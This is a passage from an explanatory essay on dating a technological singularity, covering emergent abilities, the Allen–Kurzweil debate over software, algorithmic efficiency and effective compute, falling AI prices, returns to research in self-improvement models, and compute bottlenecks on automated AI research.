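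Sinha and colleagues regard success at their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs, because real jobs offer many possible actions and often more than one correct plan. Some mistakes in real work are also easy to notice and undo, which would help a system last longer than the formula predicts. Extra computation can make up for an unsuitable method, but an ordinary program could add the same 2,176 numbers perfectly with a few thousand operations, a tiny fraction of what GPT-5 used.

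### Whether abilities appear suddenly

If abilities improved smoothly with computation, there would be no natural place to put a threshold. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, argued that some do not. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. (Other researchers use the word for any ability that developers did not explicitly train, as *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out, but that sense has no bearing on thresholds.)

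In the best-known reply, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the scoring often produces the jumps. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%, its score on whole answers rises from 0.1% to 11%, 35%, 60% and 90%. The first model seems to have no ability and the last seems to have mastered the task, even though accuracy per digit never changed abruptly.

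The arithmetic is the same as for long tasks, and it supports both sides. The accuracy of individual digits is useful for forecasting progress because it can show an improvement long before the score does. But a customer who needs the right answer can't use one with only eight correct digits, so for that customer the ability does arrive over a fairly narrow range of computation.

But scoring doesn't explain every jump. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites studies that found sharp jumps even on continuous measures, which give partial credit. It also describes an analysis of 34 models. After about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, every model with more than one layer abruptly became better at using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. The review favours the view that a model does no better than chance on a difficult task until its loss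 falls below a critical level. Computation would then matter mainly through its effect on loss, and a well-trained small model could pass the critical level before a badly trained large one.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what happens inside models when an ability jumps. They used Pythia, a family of small open models whose developers saved copies at 154 points during training. They had ten versions at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, that differed only in their random start. In one test, the models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The researchers tracked the probability that a model gave to the correct next token, which would have shown any gradual progress. The probability stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

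The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, which control what earlier tokens the model draws on. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Afterwards, some focused on the previous token and others on the place to copy from. When the researchers transplanted the later attention patterns into a copy of the model saved just before the jump, that copy could immediately do most of the task. This is strong evidence that, in these models, the internal workings change abruptly.

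The result is weaker evidence for a threshold in computation, because models of the same size, trained in the same way, acquired the ability at very different times, and some of the smaller ones never did. All ten versions succeeded at 160 million weights and at 410 million, and larger models generally succeeded earlier. More computation therefore made the ability more likely to appear, but there was no single amount at which it did. The models were tiny and the tasks simple, and the abilities that matter for a singularity probably depend on many such changes. If those changes come at different times, their average could look smooth even though each is sudden.

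The odds also depend on design. When researchers nudged a model towards the attention pattern they knew to be correct for an artificial puzzle, it learned the puzzle almost immediately. On the same kind of puzzle, MLP-Mixer, an architecture that combines tokens without attention heads, learned the correct pattern about ten times as efficiently as the standard architecture. An equivalent change for a more important ability could bring that ability forward by years without more chips.

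## Software and algorithms

In dating the singularity, Kurzweil assumes that someone will have found programs that make machines intelligent by the time the hardware exists, but his calculation does not estimate when that will happen. Chip factories can double their output without anyone learning how thinking works, so computing capacity could reach any threshold decades before the necessary software exists.

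Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made the best-known case that faster hardware won't bring about a singularity without better software, in a 2011 essay for *MIT Technology Review*, *The Singularity Isn't Near*. Kurzweil replied in the same magazine. Their exchange is still a good place to start, partly because both sides turned out to be wrong about where the software would come from.

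### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves accept that a singularity might happen one day but dispute the predicted date. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs new software, because running today's programs faster would not be enough. Researchers could get that software by understanding the brain scientifically, by duplicating a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves think all three will take until well after 2045.

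According to passages collected in *Existential risk from AI*, understanding the brain in time for a predicted singularity would require neuroscience to speed up enormously, and there is no sign of this happening. The passages describe scientific progress as irregular, with long stretches of slow laboratory work, unpredictable insights and an occasional new theory that makes researchers reconsider what they thought was settled.

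Allen and Greaves also expect progress to be slowed by what they call the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each further step takes more work than the last. Allen and Greaves believe that this rise in complexity must end eventually, because a brain has a finite number of neurons and obeys physical laws, but they don't expect it to end soon. Critics often leave out this concession, but Wladawsky-Berger (2015), who quotes their essay at length and largely agrees with it, includes it.

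Duplicating a brain has the same problem, because a scan shows how the parts connect but not how they behave. Allen and Greaves compare this to simulating a bird's flight with only a complete diagram of its anatomy.

Allen and Greaves thought AI researchers were trying to build intelligence from scratch in the wrong order. Children acquire general knowledge first and then refine it, whereas researchers had built systems with deep knowledge of narrow subjects and tried to combine them into something general. Allen and Greaves expected that fixing this would take many discoveries and probably whole new approaches, whose timing could not be predicted.

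AI Impacts finds that Allen and Greaves's essay gives too little support for its claims that neuroscience and AI are progressing too slowly. Allen and Greaves didn't measure how much work remained or how fast it was progressing, so they couldn't rule out that even slow research would reach a distant goal within 34 years.

### Kurzweil's case for the software

Kurzweil wrote in his book that hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and he argued that the software would be ready. In AI Impacts' reconstruction of his argument, the resolution of brain-scanning tools was doubling every year, and databases of scans and models were growing at roughly the same rate. Researchers had also been quick to turn new data into working models of brain regions. He concluded that understanding of the brain was also growing exponentially.

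AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil never estimates this progress in years or compares it with hardware progress, so readers can't tell whether the software would be ready in time. Doubling the data in a database doesn't necessarily double what researchers understand. Even if understanding did double every year, the date would depend on how much more of it they needed. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take about ten years and a millionfold increase about twenty. Kurzweil and his critics made opposite claims about this understanding, but nobody had a unit for measuring it, so neither side could show which increase was needed.

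Kurzweil's reply to Allen, excerpted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), adds three arguments. One compares research to a gas to answer the point about irregular discoveries. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the gas as a whole is very predictable, and he thinks technology is too. The comparison works if progress is the sum of many small contributions, but not if most of it comes from a few large discoveries, which won't average out.

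His second argument is that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen supposes, because its design has to fit in the genome. In his earlier reply to Kelly, Kurzweil put the genome at 30 to 100 million bytes after compression. A brain has about 100 trillion connections, so most of its structure must consist of repeated patterns. This is a fair reply to the claim that every circuit has its own separate design, but a short design can still be hard to find, just as an eight-digit combination can be hard to guess. Kurzweil grants that experience adds a great deal of information to a brain, and says the same is true of AI systems.

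Third, he pointed to how fast algorithms had improved. In 2010 the US president's science advisers had written that in many areas, better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Their main example was linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest way to schedule a factory. Martin Grötschel, an optimisation expert, had told them that one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about a minute by 2003.

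Cutting a computation from 82 years to one minute is a speed-up of about 43 million times, of which Grötschel attributed a factor of roughly 1,000 to processors and 43,000 to algorithms. He also reported a 30,000-fold algorithmic gain between 1991 and 2008 for a harder variant of the problem, in which some quantities must be whole numbers.

These examples are much weaker evidence about AI. The advisers wrote that progress in speech recognition, translation and chess was difficult to quantify because programs had got better as well as faster. Thompson (2021) points out in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* that the advisers' broad conclusion rested on data about linear solvers, which may not be typical. To find out what is typical, Thompson and Sherry (2021) reviewed 57 textbooks and nearly 1,140 research papers. They found that about half of all families of algorithms had improved little or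 not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in completely new ways. Algorithms had generally improved less than hardware for problems of moderate size, but more than hardware for very large ones.

### How the argument turned out

The most capable AI systems of 2026 came from machine learning. Developers trained large, fairly uniform networks on enormous amounts of text, then trained them further on particular skills. The resulting systems could handle a wide range of tasks, including PhD-level science questions, even though developers built them without the scientific understanding of cognition that Allen and Greaves had said such software required.

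Brain scanning didn't supply the software. Kurzweil can say that he never depended on it entirely, because he told Kelly that reverse-engineering the brain was "along the lines of an existence proof" and not the only source of algorithms. His passing remark about learning has held up better than his main argument. The program that trains a language model is tiny compared with the finished model, because most of what the model contains comes from its training text. Allen and Greaves were also partly right about the order of work, since language models learn general material before special skills, much as they said children do.

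This outcome weakens the original objection that hardware sits idle until somebody writes the software, because training uses extra hardware to produce better software. How much better depends on the algorithm. Researchers have tried to measure this since 2020, but neither side had such estimates in 2011.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

If training a model to a certain level of performance took C operations with last year's method and takes C/3 with this year's, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Effective compute, the quantity in Cotra's forecast, adjusts the number of operations for such gains since a base year. If a laboratory performs 10^24 operations with methods three times as efficient as the base year's, its effective compute is 3 × 10^24 operations, because the old methods would have needed that many for the same result.

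In the next table, which starts from 1, hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, about the recent pace for AI chips, and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year.

| Years | Physical computation | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 9 | 56 |
| 5 | 98 | 243 | 24,000 |
| 10 | 9,500 | 59,000 | 560 million |

Because the two gains multiply, logarithms are the natural way to divide the credit between them. The natural logarithm of hardware's 2.5-fold gain is 0.92 and that of algorithms' threefold gain is 1.10, so hardware accounts for 45% of the growth and algorithms for 55%. At these rates, a billionfold increase, the size of Kurzweil's threshold, takes nearly 23 years in physical computation but just over ten in effective compute.

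### Measuring the gain

The threefold figure is close to what researchers have estimated for language models, although they did not understand at first what they were measuring. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, studied how much computation image-recognition programs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a program from 2012. By 2019 programs needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year.

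Language models are harder to compare in this way, since few of them reach exactly the same level. Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of them in 2024 and estimated that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, doubling every eight months. The usual approach resembles one that economists use for productivity. They work out how much growth more machinery and labour can explain, and attribute whatever is left to better technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) writes the AI version as

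capability = A × T

where T is training computation and A is the state of algorithms. Nobody observes A directly, so researchers divide measured capability by T and call the result A.

A residual of this kind can include errors made elsewhere in the estimate. Efficient models also tended to have large training budgets, so the effects of efficiency and budget are hard to separate. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might cut the estimated gain about tenfold.

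Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models, removed one modern improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation a model then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements made less than a twofold difference. Together, the tested improvements made models 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading type of network before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so their effects partly overlap.

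The researchers then added published estimates for three improvements they hadn't tested: better training text, better ways of dividing text into tokens, and "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token. That brought the total to about 76-fold, which is still about 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

Most of the missing gain appeared in experiments that varied model size. The Transformer, which replaced the LSTM, needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one, and its advantage kept growing with scale. Extrapolating this trend to the training budgets of 2023, about 10^22 operations, gives a 352-fold gain from switching to Transformers. At that scale, Hoffmann's better balance between model size and training text contributes another 3.7-fold gain, and everything else contributes 2.6-fold.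 Together, these multiply to a gain of about 3,360-fold.

That is still 6.5 times less than Ho's estimate of 22,000-fold, but the yearly rates are closer than Gundlach and colleagues' comparison suggests. They compare their own 2.1-fold a year with Ho's 2.8-fold, but 22,000-fold over the same eleven years is only about 2.5-fold a year.

The 352-fold figure is uncertain because it comes from models with at most 29 million weights and an extrapolation across several orders of magnitude. Few people have studied how to train large LSTMs well, so better settings might narrow the gap. When the researchers varied the difference between the two trends by 25% in each direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain they could explain.

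Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the algorithmic progress they could account for, measured on a log scale, to one change of architecture. Most of the other inventions they examined contributed a gain of less than 1.5-fold each. If they are right, the history of algorithms looks more like Allen and Greaves's account of science than like Kurzweil's comparison of technological progress to a gas.

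### An efficiency gain that depends on chips

A single invention can keep becoming more valuable as computing budgets grow, because of the power laws that describe how loss falls with computation. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor falls as C^−0.08 with an old method and as C^−0.10 with a new one, where C is the computing budget and the exponents are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. To match the new method at a budget of C, the old one needs a budget proportional to C^(0.10/0.08), or C^1.25. When the new method's budget grows 10,000-fold, the old one's has to grow 100,000-fold to keep up, so the new method's measured advantage rises tenfold with no further invention.

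The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline, and two baselines can give different but correct rates. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts model every year with a growing budget. The model's algorithmic efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it is always twice that of an ordinary Transformer, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

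The worked example above divides growth into 45% hardware and 55% algorithms as though either could continue without the other. If part of the threefold gain in efficiency comes from using old inventions at larger scales, a halt in chip production would stop that part too. At budgets of only about 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate around 20-fold algorithmic progress over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law, a doubling every two years.

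*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers an extreme version of this dependence, replacing the usual formula with

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min means the smaller of the two. Let A and T both be 100, so that capability is 10,000. If researchers find algorithms a hundred times as good, A becomes 10,000 but capability stays at 10,000, because there isn't enough computation to exploit them. If the laboratory then gets ten times the chips, capability rises to a million. With the old algorithms it would have risen only to 100,000.

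In a world like that, computing capacity would be a better guide than Allen and Greaves supposed, since software could not advance far unless capacity grew too. But the same work gives a reason to doubt this, because researchers may have found methods that suit large-scale computing only because their computing capacity was growing. If chips became scarce, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well on a small scale, and we can't tell from the past record how many they would find.

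### The price of a fixed score

Most people who use AI care more about the price of an answer than the cost of training the model. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimates of the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

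Their leading example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. A version of OpenAI's o3 model, released in January 2025, could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall. (The score allows for lucky guesses. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a news account of the research, it means getting 81.25% of the questions right.)

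That example is far from typical, since a 13-fold yearly fall would have cut the price only about 47-fold in 18 months. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and slow to 4.7-fold a year two years later. This may be because the first company to reach a score can charge extra until competitors catch up, but Epoch AI did not test that explanation.

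Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the fall. The performance per dollar of AI chips has been improving about 1.3-fold a year. Dividing 13 by 1.3 leaves a tenfold improvement from other causes, so chips account for about a tenth of the fall on a log scale. This may understate their contribution, because their capacity to run agents also rose about 1.8-fold per rated operation in the year to mid-2026. If all of that counts as a further saving, hardware contributed 2.3-fold a year, and other causes still account for between five- and sixfold, or about two-thirds of the fall on a log scale.

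Roodman and Bye compare AI with hardware using a different figure, saying that AI is getting cheaper six times as fast as computation did. According to Pplware, the cost of computation fell by a factor of 1.51 a year between 1940 and 2001. "Six times" is a ratio of logarithms. At that rate, computation took about six years to become 13 times cheaper, a drop that takes AI about one year.

Algorithmic efficiency explains only part of the remainder. Prices also fall when companies accept lower profits or larger losses. A developer can spend more on training a small model so that it matches a large one, which makes each answer cheaper but may not reduce the total amount of computation. Some developers may also train models specifically for the tests, in which case a lower price for a given score doesn't mean a lower price for other work. The estimate also assumes that customers always switch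 to the cheapest adequate model, but few do.

The rate also varies between tests. Epoch AI found falls of 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Earlier estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) differ even more. One study put the fall in the cost of a correct answer at 24.5-fold a year on the mathematics test MATH 500 but only 3.23-fold on another, AIME 2024. Epoch AI's earlier work on token prices found falls of 10- to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance. The data also cover a short period. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, dates the 13-fold rate from 2023, and there is only coarser evidence for the two years before.

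### Effective compute as a replacement

Counting chips ignores software, so effective compute adjusts the count for algorithmic progress. Cotra's forecast included this progress but underestimated it, while Kurzweil's calculation omitted it.

The date when effective compute reaches Kurzweil's threshold of 10^35 operations a second depends on the base year. The AI chips made in the year to mid-2026 perform about 1.9 × 10^22 operations a second. If 2026 is the base year and effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, a year's production reaches the threshold around 2041, seventeen years sooner than physical computation would at current growth rates. If the base year is 2012 and Ho's 22,000-fold gain is applied to every chip, which is a generous assumption, this year's production is already equivalent to 4 × 10^26 operations a second. That is four times Kurzweil's figure for all human brains, and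 it moves the threshold date to about 2036. With the 3,360-fold gain of Gundlach and colleagues, the same chips fall slightly short of his figure for all human brains.

Changing the base year doesn't change any fact about the machines or their programs. The choice cancels out when comparing one year's AI with another's, but not when comparing AI with brains. For that comparison, Kurzweil would need to know which year's software gets as much from each operation as a brain does. This adds another unknown to the old question of how to measure a brain in calculations.

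Algorithmic efficiency has also improved at different rates in image recognition, language modelling and competition mathematics, so a single multiplier cannot show how much each has improved. A singularity in Good's sense depends on the task of designing better machines, and nobody has measured algorithmic efficiency for that task.

Outsiders may not be able to observe algorithmic progress as they can observe chip sales. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that leading developers may keep innovations secret, or find ones that work only with their own combination of models, hardware and supporting software. Even the inventors may not recognize an improvement, because a method that works well at large scales can look mediocre in a small experiment, or even worse than the old one. A laboratory might have to use a great deal of computation to find out.

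The most serious difficulty with efficiency multipliers is that they can't measure progress on tasks that older methods could not do at all. A multiplier compares the computation that two methods need to reach the same result, so both must be able to reach it. If a program can take in only the last hundred words of a book, making it a billion times larger won't help it answer a question about the first chapter. A program that reads the whole book can answer the question, but no multiplier expresses this improvement because no amount of computation would be enough for the first program.

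Some advances in language models are already hard to express as a gain in effective compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models improved performance about as much as ten times the training computation would have, though reasoning models use more computation for each answer. That may be a fair average over many tests, but in Sinha's addition tests, reasoning models outperformed models that had to answer directly by far more than a tenfold increase in size could make up. Good's ultraintelligent machine would be a more extreme case. No earlier program could do its work at any size, so its gain in effective compute would have no defined value.

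## When machines improve the machines

Computing capacity and effective compute are both levels, so anyone who uses them to date a singularity has to choose a threshold. The alternative is to look for the point at which progress starts to speed itself up. This is closer to Good's intelligence explosion, which doesn't depend on reaching a particular number of machines.

### Infinitely many doublings in four years

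The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published the simplest version of the argument in 1985, and Yudkowsky restated it in 1996. Hutter calls it the most compelling argument for a singularity. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that AI systems as able as human engineers take over the research. After two years, their computers are twice as fast. The AI systems run on those computers, so they now do two years' work in one. The next doubling therefore takes one year, the one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. Together with the first two years, these intervals add up to four years, so an infinite number of doublings would fit into that time.

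If this is right, Hutter notes, Moore's law implies its own breakdown, because progress would speed up beyond the law's rate instead of slowing down as people usually expect. Physical limits probably rule out infinite speed, but today's machines are so far from those limits that he would accept the result as a reasonable approximation to a singularity.

One assumption behind the argument is that research consists entirely of thinking. A chip factory takes years to build however fast its designers think, so the later intervals could not shrink to weeks unless construction also sped up. Another is that every doubling takes the same amount of work, two years at the original speed. The second assumption matters more because relaxing it shows where the threshold is.

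If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, and researchers also become twice as fast each time, every doubling still takes two years and growth is an ordinary exponential. If the work less than doubles each time, the intervals between doublings shrink and add up to a finite time. If the work more than doubles, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

### A threshold at one

Kurzweil's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, contains a general equation for this kind of growth:

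dW/dt = W^a

W is the state of the technology, which Kurzweil takes to be knowledge of how to build computers, and a measures how strongly W feeds back on its own growth. When a is 1, W grows exponentially. Now take a = 2 and add a constant c to set the pace, so that dW/dt = cW². Dividing by W² and integrating from a starting value of 1 gives

1 − 1/W = ct, or W = 1/(1 − ct)

If c is 1/4 per year, W reaches 2 after two years, 4 after three, and 8 after three and a half, and becomes infinite after four. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, which matches Solomonoff's intervals. W also becomes infinite at a finite date for any other a above 1, and a higher a makes that date earlier.

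Economists usually express the same condition as returns to research, the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. If each doubling of the technology takes twice as much work as the last, effort has to double each time to keep the pace steady, so the returns are one. The next table assumes that the machines do all the research, doubling the effort doubles the work done in a year, and the first doubling of the technology takes two years.

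| Work needed, compared with the previous doubling | Returns to research | a | Years for successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | No limit | 2 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Infinite after 4 years |
| 1.41 times | 2 | 1.5 | 2, 1.4, 1, 0.7 | Infinite after 6.8 years |
| 2 times | 1 | 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential |
| 2.83 times | 0.67 | 0.5 | 2, 2.8, 4, 5.7 | Growth slows |

Returns to research have a real threshold at one, just as an epidemic dies out if each patient infects 0.9 others and spreads if each infects 1.1. Kurzweil's curve doesn't change in this way when machine capacity passes a billion times that of all brains. Measuring returns to research also doesn't require converting brain capacity into machine capacity, because a doubling is the same in cps or FLOP/s.

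Kurzweil preferred his double exponential to growth of this kind, partly because of how he valued networks. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, proposed that a network of n users is worth n². Kurzweil thought this was too high and used n × log(n) instead. If knowledge grew by Metcalfe's formula, a would be 2. Under Kurzweil's formula, the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of W, which is too slow for W to reach infinity.

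The threshold is sharp in the equation but would be hard to see in practice. If a were 1.1 and the first doubling took two years, the equation would reach infinity in about 30 years. Over the first decade, the doubling time would fall only from two years to 16 months, which an observer could easily attribute to luck. Crossing the threshold would also not by itself be a singularity in Vinge's sense. Machines that were good at improving algorithms but poor at most other things could cross it, and people might still follow events easily for years.

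### Whether improvements get harder too quickly

In 2016 the computer scientist Toby Walsh argued that self-improvement would run into diminishing returns. He wrote that the easy improvements come early, and that a system might improve itself infinitely many times while its total gain stayed below some ceiling. Yampolskiy replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that diminishing gains can still add up to infinity. For example, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit, although each term is smaller than the last.

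This is correct but offers little support for an explosion. The first million terms of that series add up to about 14, and reaching 100 takes more than 10^43 terms. Yampolskiy's example therefore shows that improvement need not reach a ceiling, but whether it explodes still depends on how quickly the improvements arrive.

Yampolskiy thinks Walsh's strongest objection is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. In arguing for the singularity, Chalmers assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next system. Yampolskiy answers that a machine superior to people at everything would also be superior at AI research, but he grants that there might be no improvements left for it to find.

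The philosopher David Thorstad takes the argument from diminishing returns further in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He contends that the hypothesis requires fast growth to continue for a long time, and that ideas normally get harder to find. Among other examples, he cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the same pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where a fixed number of researchers would have produced slower and slower growth.

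But the figures for chips can also be used against Thorstad's argument. While the number of researchers rose 18-fold, a little over four doublings, chip density doubled about 21 times. That gives returns to research of about five. Each doubling was only slightly harder than the last. If the number of researchers had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, it would have risen about two-million-fold. A technology can therefore show clear diminishing returns and still be well above the threshold. The estimate of five is probably too high, since it attributes all the progress to researchers, when it also depended on expensive new factories and better design software.

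Thorstad also points to bottlenecks, stages of the work that do not speed up when the rest does. This objection is harder to answer because the calculation for chips assumes that machines can supply everything research needs. Research on AI software needs computation, which machines might not be able to supply.

### Software progress on a fixed stock of chips

A feedback loop that runs only through software avoids the delay of building factories. Better algorithms let the same chips do more research, which in turn finds better algorithms. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that this loop could overcome diminishing returns once AI systems can do all AI research. They consider two things that could slow it: the months it takes to train a new system from scratch and the computation that experiments require. They conclude that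 researchers could find ways around both.

In a follow-up for the same research group, Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled how large such an explosion would be. The result depends on how much full automation initially speeds up research, on the returns to research, and on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. They estimated a chance of about 60% that more than three years' progress would happen in under one year, and about 20% that more than ten years' progress would. Even in their optimistic cases the explosion ends, because the equation stops applying when software nears its limit.

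Whether experiments would slow the cycle of machines improving machines depends on how far researchers can replace computation with thought. A researcher may learn as much from one well-designed trial as from ten careless ones. But someone eventually has to test an idea on a large model, and even a well-designed test requires computation.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with the elasticity of substitution between labour and computation, σ. If σ is 2, a laboratory that weights the two equally and gets a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips would increase its research output about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, its output would not quite double, however many more researchers it added. When σ is above one, the inputs can replace each other, and an explosion needs only returns to research above one. When σ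 is below one, an explosion would require algorithms to get easier to find as they improve, so that even a fixed number of human researchers would set it off. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible.

They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If computation and researchers are good substitutes, laboratories should have bought far more computation per researcher, and they did. The estimate of 2.58 means that doubling wages relative to the price of computation raises computation per researcher about sixfold.

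The answer reversed when Whitfill and Wu counted experiments at close to the size of the leading models instead of raw computation. If training the largest models takes ten times as much computation, a laboratory needs ten times as much to run the same number of full-size trials. Better algorithms don't help, because they improve the efficiency of training and experiments equally. With this measure, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

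| | Raw computation | Experiments near full size |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate of σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Since 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| With computation priced differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| If right, fixed chips | Need not stop an explosion | Almost certainly stop one |

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and no data on how much computation each company used for research. They assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption nearly fixes the number of full-size experiments. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computation that year for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Whitfill and Wu describe the estimates in their robustness checks as qualitatively similar,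 but the 0.89 is below one, while their main result is above one.

In August 2026, OpenAI seems to have had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on. After signs that its newest model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities, the company allowed experiments on it only in more secure facilities. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the chips allocated to this class of model fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved other experiments onto the freed chips so quickly that they made up about 85% of the loss.

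If full-size experiments limit progress, computing capacity matters again, though in a different role from the one Kurzweil gave it. It would determine how fast machines can improve machines, and progress could accelerate only as fast as laboratories obtained more chips for experiments. The relevant measure would be the number of chips that the leading laboratories use for research.

### Learning more from each experiment

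Researchers can loosen this limit by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems do this on eight research problems, such as selecting training text or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each system proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI programmer, the same one for every participant, wrote the code and ran it on a single H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt at each problem was the standard.

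The score is the computation the best expert used divided by the computation the model used to reach the same result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed about 17 hours of chip time to match what the best expert achieved in 40. An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The leading models' scores doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled every three months since.

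Another measure from the same runs doesn't show this apparent acceleration, which would fit the theory. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared the quality of the final results, regardless of the computation used, they found a doubling time of 14.6 months for the whole period and no significant change in pace. The two measures probably differ because results improve slowly towards the end of a run, so a model that is slightly better throughout can reach the expert's final score in half the time and still finish only slightly ahead.

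The problems were also more convenient than most research because each came with a fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored gains smaller than that variation, while one leading model rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

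Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 submissions from AI systems and found no component new to the literature in any of them. They found none in the human submissions either, most of which combined known methods, so the result is little evidence about whether people are more inventive. It may only mean that 40 hours on one chip is too short for a new idea to improve results. But Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the algorithmic progress they could explain to a single new architecture, and TasteVal provides no evidence that AI systems can produce another. TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of which problems to work on.

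Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The probability that better research judgement alone would set off a self-sustaining acceleration rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They rightly call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes that judgement improves as quickly in research on thousands of chips running in parallel as on one chip running one experiment at a time.

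### The machines' share of the work

Laboratories have also published figures on how much of their research is already done by AI. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude, its family of models, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Claude does about a quarter of the work, which is a large share, but research may not be much faster as a result. If Claude had taken over 26% of a fixed list of tasks and finished them instantly, while everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be smaller with the same share. If people do 100 units of work as before and Claude adds 35 units that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, Claude's share is again 26%, but the most important work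 takes just as long. The gain could also be larger with the same share, if Claude's results made people's own work more productive.

The share of code that AI writes is an even poorer measure of research speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Yet in a risk report that August, Anthropic judged that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

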